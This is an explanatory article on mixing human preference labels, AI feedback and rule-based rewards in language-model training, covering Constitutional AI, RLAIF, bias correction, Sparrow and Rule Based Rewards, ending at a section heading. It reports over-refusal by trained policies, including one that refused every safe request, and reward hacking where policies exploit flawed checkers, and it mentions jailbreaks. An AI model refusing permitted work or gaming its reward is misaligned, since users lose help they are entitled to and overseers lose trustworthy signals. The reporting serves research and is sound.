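# Mixing Human Comparisons, AI Feedback and Rule-Based Rewards in Language Model Training

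## The three kinds of training signal and where they can be combined

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. At that stage it often continues a question with more text of the same sort instead of answering it, so developers turn it into an assistant in a further phase called post-training. In much of post-training, the model writes responses to prompts, each response gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

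Three kinds of signal can supply the score. A human comparison is a person's judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. AI feedback is a language model's judgment of a response or a pair of responses, used in place of a person's. A rule-based reward is a score that software computes from explicit rules. Large training efforts commonly use several of these. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, cites NVIDIA's use of human preference data alongside feedback from language models, and lists reinforcement learning on answers checked by a program as a standard part of post-training. A recipe may state how much of each signal goes in, but how much each one changes the model depends on the signals' numerical form.

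### One prompt, two replies

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Anthropic introduced training on AI feedback under written principles, includes a prompt that asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. Reply A agrees and names a fictitious app for the job. Reply B says that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy, advises against it and warns of legal trouble.

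In a human comparison, a crowdworker reads both replies and picks B, and the dataset gains one entry that records the prompt, with B as chosen and A as rejected. The entry doesn't record why the worker preferred B or by how much. The choice also depends on the worker's instructions. In earlier work, Bai and colleagues had simply asked workers to choose the more harmless reply, and they later concluded that this had probably produced a good deal of data favoring evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". Under those instructions, a worker comparing reply B with that flat refusal might well have picked the refusal.

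For AI feedback, the researchers show a separate language model the same conversation, a principle, and the two replies as options (A) and (B). They draw the principle at random for each pair from a constitution, here a written list of 16 principles. One principle is to choose the less harmful reply, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The prompt ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers record the probability the model assigns to each option as the continuation. If the probabilities after rescaling are 0.08 for A and 0.92 for B, the label is 0.92 in favor of B, so it includes a degree of confidence that a single human choice lacks. Lambert writes that in more recent practice, the judging model usually explains its reasoning before selecting an answer.

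A rule-based reward can score a reply without comparing it to another. For example, a reply might earn one point for staying under 100 words, one for declining the request, and one for giving a reason for declining. A reply that meets only one of these rules earns 1 point, and a reply that meets all three earns 3. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, a method for safety training, works roughly this way.

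A program can check the word count, and it will return the same result every time. Judging whether a reply declines and whether it gives a reason depends on meaning, so developers use a grader, a language model that scores responses against a rule or rubric during training. Lambert prints a rubric for a request to suggest museum artifacts. One hard rule in the rubric requires exactly five artifacts, which a program could count approximately. Another requires each artifact to come from a different culture and period, which can't be checked without understanding the response.

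Graders are similar to AI feedback because both use a language model to read replies. A grader therefore brings a language model's errors into a signal that people tend to think of as mechanical. The two differ mainly in what the model is asked to do. A grader checks one reply against one narrow criterion written in advance, while AI feedback in the constitutional style gives an overall verdict.

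### How comparisons become a score

One reason to ask people for comparisons instead of ratings is that people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, each rater's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts agreed more closely when they compared pairs.

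Training needs a number for each single response, however, so developers fit a reward model: a language model with a small added layer that outputs one score, r, for a prompt and a response. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit the scores, training minimizes a loss for each labeled pair, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the labeler made:

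loss = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) tabulates the loss for several score gaps. The loss is 0.0486 when the chosen response leads by 3 and 0.3133 when it leads by 1. When the model has the order wrong, the loss is 1.3133 at a deficit of 1 and 3.0486 at a deficit of 3. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap equals one minus the predicted probability of the correct order, so it is about twenty times as large for a pair the model gets wrong by 3 as for one it gets right by 3.

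These formulas use only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Lambert makes this point explicitly, as do Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's work. Comparisons therefore determine the score only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A reward model's score of zero has no meaning on its own, unlike a rule checker's zero, which means that the response failed.

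The scale of the scores is a subtler problem. It depends on how decisive the labels are. Suppose many labelers judge replies like A and B, and some share of them favor B. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives the value that fits best:

| Share of labels favoring B | Best-fitting gap, r_B − r_A |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

If every label favors B, no finite gap between the scores fits best, and the gap keeps growing until training stops. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same relation in terms of labeler noise. When the noise setting doubles, a labeler who was right 90% of the time on a pair is right only 75% of the time, as if the difference in quality between the two options had halved. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024)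 treats an annotator's ability as a number that multiplies the difference in quality. Labels alone can't distinguish a more able annotator from a larger difference in quality between the responses.

Developers can also set the scale by hand, sometimes without meaning to. When Bai and colleagues let the judging model reason before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked best. According to the table above, this limits the best-fitting gap to 0.41, even for the clearest pairs.

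Scores from two sources thus share no common unit. Suppose one reward model is fitted to human comparisons and another to AI feedback, and they disagree on a pair. People favor A 75% of the time, and the AI labels favor B 90% of the time. If the two scores are added with equal weights, B wins by 1.10, because the AI signal contributes a gap of 2.20 and the human signal a gap of 1.10. If the AI labels are capped at 60%, A wins by 0.69. The mixture weight, the number by which a developer multiplies each signal, is the same in both cases, but the effective weight, how much a signal moves the training update, is different. A rule score adds a third unit, the number of points its author chose. A more decisive source arguably deserves more influence when its labels come from independent human votes, but an AI judge that repeats the same mistake on every pair also produces decisive labels.

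### What reinforcement learning does with a score

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward scores it, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make that response more or less probable. The direction and size of the change depend on the advantage, which is how much better or worse the response scored than the others in the comparison. Suppose the policy generates four responses to one prompt, with scores of 5, 3, 3 and 1. Their average is 3, so the advantages are +2, 0, 0 and −2. The first response becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the middle two stay about as likely as before. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares responses within such a group.

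Subtracting the average removes any constant added to every score, so the reward model's arbitrary zero doesn't affect the advantages. Doubling every score still doubles every advantage, so the model's arbitrary scale matters unless the algorithm rescales the result. In a mixture, a rule that all four replies pass adds the same amount to each score, so it has no effect on the advantages, whatever its weight.

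Most recipes also penalize the policy for drifting away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues maximize the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. Without this penalty, the policy can learn responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the training score rises but the behavior it was meant to measure does not improve. Because the penalty is subtracted from the reward, its relative strength also depends on the reward's scale, and halving all rewards has the same effect on the optimum as doubling τ.

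### Why developers mix signals

The three kinds of signal differ widely in price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label less than a cent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, points out that a program-checked reward is nearly free to run but works only for tasks that a program can check, which mostly rules out open-ended helpfulness. Graders can extend rules to open-ended tasks, but someone has to write the rubric, often a new one for every prompt.

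The signals also fail in different ways. Human labels are noisy. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators agreed on which of two quality levels was better in 66.2% of cases, although they generally saw different versions of the outputs. Trained raters following a guideline can be more consistent. In *Play Favorites* (2025), all three members of an in-house panel gave the same rating 81% of the time. Human raters are also often suspected of favoring longer answers. About 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance in *JudgmentBench* was associated with length, but the better answers also tended to be longer, so this does not establish a bias.

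AI judges err more consistently than human annotators. They tend to favor a reply because of its position, so *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) has its judge decide every pair twice with the sides swapped. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no such bias in human annotators. Several studies that Lambert cites also found that models prefer their own responses. Checking whether AI judges agree helps somewhat in identifying unreliable labels. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, AI labels matched the human consensus on 77.4% of pairs where three AI votes were unanimous and on 57.9% where they split. The sample was only 100 pairs, but it suggests that even unanimous AI judges disagree with people fairly often.

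Lambert sums this up with the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Human bias is only relatively low, however. For example, crowdworkers favored evasive replies under Anthropic's early instructions. The distinction matters because collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, reaches a compatible conclusion for reinforcement learning: random errors mostly slow training, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger may derail it.

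Rule-based rewards also have errors, and the kind of error depends on the checker. Programs that compare a final answer with a reference tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three common checkers on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers, and they missed more when stronger models wrote the answers. Unit tests, which run a piece of code and inspect its output, tend instead to accept wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding the tests in one standard coding benchmark 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%.

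Model graders also lean towards accepting answers. The survey reports a comparison on a set of mathematics problems in which a program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Exceptions include a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

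The best technical argument for mixing signals is that errors pointing in different directions can partly cancel. Huang and colleagues ran a checking program first and consulted a language model only about answers the program had rejected. A policy trained on this combination averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0% with the program alone. When they replaced the language model with one they had fine-tuned for checking, the policy learned to exploit it and the gain shrank, even though the fine-tuned model scored higher on a fixed test set.

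### Where mixing can happen

Signals can be combined in the label data, before any score is computed. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, language models labeled pairs under almost the same written guideline as the human annotators. One reward model then learns from the pooled labels, and each source's weight is its share of the data. Labeling can be divided by subject, as in Constitutional AI, which took helpfulness labels from people and harmlessness labels from a model. It can also be divided by difficulty. Lambert describes work in which people label the hardest pairs and AI judges label the rest.

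Developers can instead keep the scores separate and combine them in the reward formula. The simplest way is a weighted sum. They can also multiply the scores, so that each one scales the others, or use a gate, where one signal determines whether another counts at all. The program in the experiment by Huang and colleagues worked much like a gate, determining when the language model's judgment counted.

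Signals can also be combined at the normalization step, although recipes tend to describe it as a technical detail. An algorithm may divide each signal by its own spread before adding them, or add them first and divide the total by its spread. Dividing first puts the signals in a common unit, but that unit is each signal's spread across the policy's current responses, so it shifts as the policy changes.

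Finally, a developer can use several signals without combining them in one formula. They can send mathematics problems to an answer checker and open-ended requests to a reward model, or train on preferences in one stage and on program-checked rewards in the next. The number of prompts of each type and the length of each stage then set the relative influence of the signals, as mixture weights would in a formula. The signals are combined only through their effects on the policy's parameters, and a later stage can undo part of what the policy learned in an earlier one.

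## Pooling human and AI labels in one reward model

The simplest way to combine human and AI judgments is to put both into one set of labeled pairs and fit a single reward model to it. The reward model takes only the prompt and the reply as input, not who labeled the pair or under which instructions. Where the sources disagree, it can only learn a compromise. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, pooled its human helpfulness labels and AI harmlessness labels this way.

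### How Constitutional AI produced its labels

Bai and colleagues began with a model they had trained only on human feedback about helpfulness, so it also complied with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these, and a language model generated the rest from examples. The model answered each prompt, critiqued its answer, and revised the answer in light of the critique. For each critique and revision, the researchers took the instructions from a principle they drew at random from the constitution. They collected four revisions per prompt. In the wifi example, the reply that names the fictitious app is the model's first answer, and the reply that advises against hacking is its revision.

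The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones changed less. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Reward models fitted to human labels gave each successive revision a higher harmlessness score and a lower helpfulness score, so the two goals were already in conflict before the researchers pooled any labels.

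Next, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds and the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the policy sometimes produces. This supervised stage gets the policy to give harmless replies fairly often from the start, so it needs less exploration later.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a separate language model picked the better one according to a randomly drawn principle. Before relying on such labels, Bai and colleagues tested language models on 438 comparisons with known answers. The largest models came close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, especially when they reasoned step by step before choosing.

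AI labeling produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, one per harmful prompt. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted one reward model to the combined set, and trained the policy against its scores. They note that they could have mixed human and AI labels for each criterion, but they wanted to show that the method worked without any human labels for harm. Because the labeler and the criterion changed together, it is hard to attribute the results to either one.

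### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 model snapshots, and converted them to Elo scores, a chess rating system in which only the differences between scores are meaningful. Policies trained on pooled labels were significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Letting the labeling model reason before labeling made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

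The drop in evasiveness was more striking. Earlier in 2022, Anthropic had trained an assistant on human labels alone. That assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues trace this to the crowdworkers' labels. They describe the policy trained on pooled labels as "virtually never evasive", and it usually explained why it objected to a request.

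But the instructions for the evaluators had also changed. Crowdworkers had previously just chosen the more harmless reply, while in the new tests they had to prefer a thoughtful reply over an evasive one when both were similarly harmless. The models trained on human labels still learned from comparisons collected under the old instructions. Bai and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is why the harmlessness scores of their human-trained helpful-and-harmless model declined late in training. They think it also explains why that model's lead over the helpful-only model was much smaller than in the earlier paper.

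Another difference is that the pooled-label policy started reinforcement learning from the model fine-tuned on revisions, while the comparison policies started from a pretrained model. The experiment is good evidence that the new recipe as a whole beat the old one by the new standard, but not that AI labels beat human labels collected under the same instructions.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) later made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one policy on AI labels and another on the human labels in Anthropic's public harmlessness data. Human raters, judging each reply on its own, rated 88% of the AI-label policy's replies harmless, against 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the model before reinforcement learning. An evasive reply would presumably count as harmless in this test, so a penalty for evasion is unlikely to explain the difference. On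 helpful dialogue, AI and human labels performed about equally, producing policies that beat the starting model 63% and 64% of the time, respectively. These results fit Anthropic's decision to use AI labels for harmlessness, but they don't show that human labels were needed for helpfulness.

Pooling also led to new problems when training went on too long. The policies responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea and then assured the questioner that they were worthy exactly as they were. Bai and colleagues treat these problems as over-optimization of the reward model. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, varied the principle from pair to pair, and used less confident labels. All three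 changes seemed to help, but the researchers judged the improvement mostly by reading samples.

Anthropic has since disclosed more about its principles than about its label mix. In 2023 it published the principles it was using for its Claude models, and in January 2026 it replaced them with a much longer constitution that explains the reasoning behind the values it describes. According to the announcement, Claude uses this document to generate several kinds of training data, including rankings of responses. The announcement doesn't give counts of human and AI labels, so the proportions from 2022 are not a reliable guide to how Anthropic trains its current models.

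### The unstated weights

Bai and colleagues don't state a mixture weight for helpfulness against harmlessness. Several other choices set the balance between the two, including the number of labels from each source. People supplied 42.5% of the comparisons and the AI labeler supplied 57.5%.

A simple case shows what these shares do. Suppose both sources label the same pair of replies, A and B. Let s be the share of labels that come from people, p the fraction of human labels that favor A, and q the average probability that the AI labels give to A. The pooled data then favor A with probability

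m = s·p + (1 − s)·q

If P is the probability that the reward model gives to A, its average loss on this pair is

−m·log P − (1 − m)·log(1 − P)

which is lowest when P = m. The best-fitting probability is therefore the average of the two sources' probabilities, weighted by their shares of the data.

Suppose that people prefer A to B 80% of the time and the AI labels give A a probability of 30%. (These preferences are invented, and the calculations are not from Bai and colleagues.) With Anthropic's shares of 42.5% human and 57.5% AI labels, the pooled probability for A is 0.425 × 0.8 + 0.575 × 0.3 = 0.51, so the reward model scores A only 0.05 higher than B. If the AI share rose to 60%, A and B would tie, and above that B would score higher.

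The confidence of the AI labels matters as much as their number. In the table below, only the AI label varies, while the shares and the human preference stay fixed.

| AI label's probability for A | Pooled probability for A | Best-fitting gap, r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.34 | −0.66 |
| 10% | 0.40 | −0.42 |
| 30% | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| 40% | 0.57 | +0.28 |

In every row the AI labeler prefers B, but B wins only when the labeler is confident enough. Still, pooling limits the damage one overconfident source can do. If a separate reward model is fitted to labels of 0%, the gap between its scores for A and B can grow without limit, so its score could overwhelm another model's when the two are added. In a pool, the same labels can't pull the probability below the other source's contribution, which is 0.34 here.

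When the labeling model chose directly, its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and Bai and colleagues found that using them as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the model reasoned first, its labels were near-certain. Clamping these to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and clamping them to between 40% and 60%, as the researchers eventually did, helped more.

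Differences in score gaps may explain why policies trained on unclamped labels give more extreme responses. A 90% label corresponds to a score gap of ln 9 = 2.20 between two replies, and clamping the label at 60% reduces the gap to ln 1.5 = 0.41. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, the best policy multiplies that model's odds of the better reply over the worse one by exp(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.5, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 2.25, and a gap of 2.20 multiplies them by 81.

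Clamping also changes how much each label influences the reward model during training. A label's influence equals the difference between the label and the probability that the model currently gives. When the model starts by giving both replies 50%, a human choice recorded as 100% has an influence of 0.5, and a label at a clamping limit has an influence of 0.1. If all 182,831 AI labels were at the clamping limits, they would initially have about as much influence as 36,600 human choices. The AI labels, which cover harmlessness, would then make up 57.5% of the data but have only about 21% of the initial influence.

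This calculation assumes that people and the AI labeler judged the same pairs. In the actual data, people labeled replies to ordinary requests, and the AI labeler judged replies to provocative ones. A reward model could in principle satisfy both sources by ranking replies for helpfulness on ordinary requests and for harmlessness on provocative ones. The sources conflict when what the model learns from one set of prompts affects its scores on the other. It may learn from the human labels that specific instructions beat a vague reply, and from the AI labels that declining and explaining beats specific instructions. Both lessons could apply to "How can I kill a Python process?", a routine programming question that contains an alarming verb.

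When the reward model learns conflicting preferences from different parts of the data, the preference it applies to a prompt depends on how closely that prompt resembles each part. No single training setting controls this. The prompts used in reinforcement learning then determine how often the policy is trained on each kind of case. In Anthropic's runs, about 52.5% of those prompts were designed to provoke harmful responses.

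### Pooling as a vote

With more than two possible replies, a reward model can't always match the pooled probability for every pair, because it gives each reply only one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes how the model handles these conflicts between pairs. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or whether they were told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. One of its examples is Anthropic's earlier dataset of human comparisons, which pools labels for both goals.

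A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss provably ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any reply any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes only a tendency.

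The ranking of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies are in the data. Suppose the Python question has four possible replies: a full answer, two clumsy answers and a refusal. The helpfulness labels, 42.5% of the total, rank the full answer first and the refusal last. The harmlessness labels, the other 57.5%, rank the refusal first and the full answer second. The refusal then beats the full answer in 57.5% of their comparisons. But averaged over the other three replies, the full answer wins 81% of the time, because both sets of labels rank it above the clumsy answers, while the refusal wins only 57.5%. The reward model therefore scores the full answer highest. Without the clumsy answers in the data, it would score the refusal highest.

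The choice of which replies to compare is another unstated weight. Developers usually make this choice indirectly, by deciding which model generates the pairs and how varied its samples should be.

The Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each labeler. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that learns from its users' preferences. Most users have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users and badly hurts the few who need the money. If users had rated numerically how much each answer was worth to them, fitting the average rating would have accounted for the size of that loss. Comparisons record only which answer each user preferred. Labelers who understand this also have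 a reason to misreport their preferences to shift the result.

Liu and colleagues argue that the statistical problem starts with the choice of what to estimate. A developer might want the average preference of all labelers, the preference of one group, or a compromise that no group finds very bad. Developers who pool the labels without considering these options make the choice by default.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that hidden context may matter. They report that, on Anthropic's pooled human data, the method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without using information about which instructions applied to which pair. Penalizing replies with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to prefer the output of jailbreaks, which are prompts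 written to bypass a model's safety training. Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, so replies with a wide range of scores are often dangerous.

### How 1% of the data led a model to refuse everything

OpenAI ran into a severe case of this problem with human labels alone. For *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) built a baseline from human safety data. They started with a large set of comparisons that contained no requests for unsafe content and in which annotators ranked replies only for helpfulness. They then added human comparisons on safety-related prompts, which made up about 1% of the reward model's data. Some of these prompts called for a refusal, while others were safe requests near the boundary that the model was supposed to answer, such as classifying hateful text.

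The first policy trained on this mixture refused every safe request in the evaluation set. It also got a perfect safety score.

The cause was in the replies that annotators had compared. For each prompt, they collected four replies, which they tried to make diverse, and rated them from 1 to 7. The instructions did not specify how often to include a refusal among the replies to a safe request, and only a third of the safe requests came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low. Since the data contained about as many prompts that called for a firm refusal as safe requests, the reward model was trained on three times as many examples of good refusals as bad ones.

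A 1% share could have this effect because the other 99%, the helpfulness data, had no unsafe requests and presumably few refusals, so nearly everything the reward model learned about refusals came from the safety data. A source's effective weight can depend much more on its share of the examples relevant to a particular behavior than on its share of the whole pool.

Mu and colleagues also found that the faulty reward model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same average score as helpful answers, yet the policy trained with it had a refusal rate of 100%. The researchers suggest that the near tie made the reward easier to hack. One plausible reason is that a refusal is short and easy to produce, while a helpful answer can go wrong in many ways. A pooled probability like 0.51 could cause the same problem, because it gives the policy almost no reason to avoid the easier reply.

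To repair the data, the researchers wrote about 50 refusals by hand. For every safe request, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal replies with one of these refusals, so that the reward model's training data always ranked a refusal below a better reply. The second policy no longer refused everything, but it was still overcautious. In a human evaluation, it refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered, compared with about 2% for a policy trained on helpfulness data alone. It produced no unsafe content, while the helpfulness-only policy produced some in about 6% of cases.

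AI labels wouldn't prevent this kind of failure. Mu and colleagues warn that turning instructions into comparison data is difficult whether people or models produce the labels, because the data have to cover every instruction and stay balanced. They noticed the imbalance only after a full reinforcement learning run. Correcting human data can mean discarding labels or collecting new ones. A reward model trained on labels from an outdated safety policy also produced a language model that refused too often. Their Rule Based Rewards add rule scores directly to the reward instead of first converting the rules into labels.

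### Adding AI labels to human ones for the same task

Constitutional AI used human and AI labels for different subjects. Lee and colleagues used Reddit post summaries to test whether AI labels add anything when people have already labeled the same task. They trained a single reward model on both a human-labeled and an AI-labeled dataset, used it to train a policy, and compared that policy with one trained on human labels alone.

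Adding the AI labels did not help. Against the supervised starting model, human raters preferred the combined policy 71% of the time and the human-only policy 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When raters compared the two policies directly, they chose the combined one 48% of the time.

Both policies succeeded partly because they wrote longer summaries. After a statistical correction for length, the combined policy beat the starting model 61% of the time, and the human-only policy beat it 67% of the time. The correction widens the gap between them, but it relies on a simple model of how length affects raters, which Lee and colleagues call imperfect.

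This setup probably left little room for improvement because AI labels alone had done about as well as human labels alone on the same task, with win rates of 71% and 73% in the main experiment. The AI labels also added some error. A reward model fitted to them agreed with held-out human preferences 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for one fitted to human labels. The researchers tested only one task and one way of combining the labels, so the result doesn't rule out gains from other combinations. They suggest training on AI feedback first and then refining the policy with human feedback, or using far more AI labels than human ones.

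### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

The second of these suggestions has become its own research topic. The main difficulty is that AI labelers are biased. If the AI labels on a pair average 30% in favor of A, but human labels would average 80%, adding more AI labels moves the pooled result closer to 30%.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the AI labeler's error instead of adding them to the pool. They work with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses essentially the same loss, with the policy's own probabilities taking the place of the scores. Their method needs a small set of pairs with both a human and an AI label. The corrected loss is

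(average loss on the AI-labeled pairs) − (average of [loss with the AI label − loss with the human label] on the doubly labeled pairs)

The second term estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss, and the formula subtracts that estimate. In the example, the corrected target is 0.3 − (0.3 − 0.8) = 0.8, which matches the human preference, while simple pooling gave 0.51. If different models wrote the replies in the two datasets, the method also reweights the doubly labeled pairs to resemble the AI-labeled ones.

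The number of human labels still limits how accurate the correction can be. In the error bound that Xia and colleagues derive, the term for human labels is proportional to the square root of ν/n, where n is the number of human labels and ν is the rate at which the AI labeler disagrees with people. If they disagree on a quarter of pairs, n human labels make this term as small as 4n would without the AI labels, and the saving is smaller when they disagree more often.

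In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model to write positive movie reviews. They flipped 40% of the preference labels at random to imitate an AI labeler, then restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. The policy trained on the simple mixture beat the starting model 83.9% of the time. The corrected method raised this to 93.3%, close to the 96.1% of a policy trained on entirely correct labels. The corrected method also beat simple mixing on a summarization task with a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model.

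These results are weaker evidence than they appear because the experiment tested the method on random label flips, while the method's main purpose is to remove bias. Random flips make every preference look less decisive, but they don't favor any type of reply, and the majority label on each pair stays right on average. An actual AI labeler might consistently prefer longer answers or refusals, which could reverse the ranking of whole classes of replies. Another weakness is that the "human" labels in the movie review task came from a language model, GPT-4o-mini.

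*ABC-Align* (2026) also starts from the observation that AI labels are systematically wrong and need correcting against an outside source. Its method outperformed the alternatives at every proportion of trusted labels tested, and its advantage was largest where those labels were scarcest. The paper also cites two theoretical results on the limits of such methods. The first is that if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels are available. The second is that one widely used correction can do worse than using human labels alone unless the AI labels track the human labels closely enough.

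All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. Liu and colleagues note that many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor for this reason. But in Anthropic's early harmlessness data, people working under the old instructions had rewarded evasive replies. Correcting the AI labels toward those human labels would have brought the evasiveness back.

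## Adding rule-based terms to a learned reward

Suppose a developer wants refusals to be brief and polite. If the developer turns that rule into labels, its effect depends on everything else in the pool. The alternative is to leave the reward model as it is and add points for following the rule:

total reward = learned reward + rule reward

A rule added to a learned reward applies to every reply the policy generates during training, even if the label data contained nothing similar. But the developer has to decide how much weight to give the rule relative to the learned score, which has no natural unit.

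### Sparrow's two learned scores

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used the sum of a preference score and a rule score to train Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. Both scores came from human judgments. For the preference score, raters picked the best of several replies. For the rule score, each rater received one rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to get the chatbot to break it, and recorded whether it did. A second reward model was trained on these records to estimate the probability that a dialogue breaks a given rule.

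Sparrow had 23 rules, and its rule reward was the average score over all of them. Because the preference and rule reward models had different output ranges, the researchers normalized each score by its running mean and standard deviation before adding them. They also added rewards, computed by a program, for valid and concise replies. Breaking one rule changes the rule reward by at most a twenty-third of its possible range, so a reply that raters strongly prefer can break a rule and still get a higher total reward than one that breaks none.

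Training on the preference score alone made raters prefer the chatbot much more often but also increased rule violations. Adding the rule score reduced violations, as did adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts. Raters who tried to make the final version break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

The chatbot did not improve on five rules, including those against stereotypes, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several causes. They had collected less data for these rules, and the chatbot often found web pages that supported a rule-breaking answer. Many of the raters who supplied preferences had also never worked with the rules and may have unknowingly chosen replies that broke them, in which case the preference score would have rewarded replies that the rule score penalized.

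### How Rule Based Rewards turns a policy into a score

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards also adds a rule score to a learned reward, but a prompted language model judges whether replies follow the rules. Mu and colleagues point out that Sparrow needed more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people. They labeled 518 replies themselves and used them only to refine the model's prompt.

The method starts from a written policy that assigns each type of request one of three response types. A request for malware gets a hard refusal, which consists of a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who expresses a wish to harm themselves gets a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help. A request to classify hateful text gets a full answer, labeled "comply".

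The researchers then break the policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology, uses judgmental language, or contains disallowed content. For each proposition, they give the grader the conversation, a description of the policy and a few examples, and record the probabilities of yes and no. The apology proposition might therefore get 0.97 instead of a plain yes. They use narrow questions because they found language models more accurate at these than at rating a reply against a long policy.

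The propositions also determine five classes of reply:

- ideal
- acceptable, with minor flaws of style
- unacceptable, though logical and free of disallowed content
- illogical
- disallowed

The researchers calculate the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions attached to it, then rescaling so that the probabilities of the five classes add up to 1. A proposition can count differently for different response types. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesired in a hard one.

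The proposition and class probabilities are the features, φ_i. There are 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests that the model should answer. Each feature has a weight, w_i, and the total reward for a prompt and reply is

R_total = R_learned + Σ w_i φ_i

In the main experiments, R_learned comes from the reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. On requests that call for a hard refusal, its scores did not separate perfect refusals, flawed refusals and disallowed answers, so the rule term has to determine nearly all of the ranking on those prompts.

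### Fitting the weights

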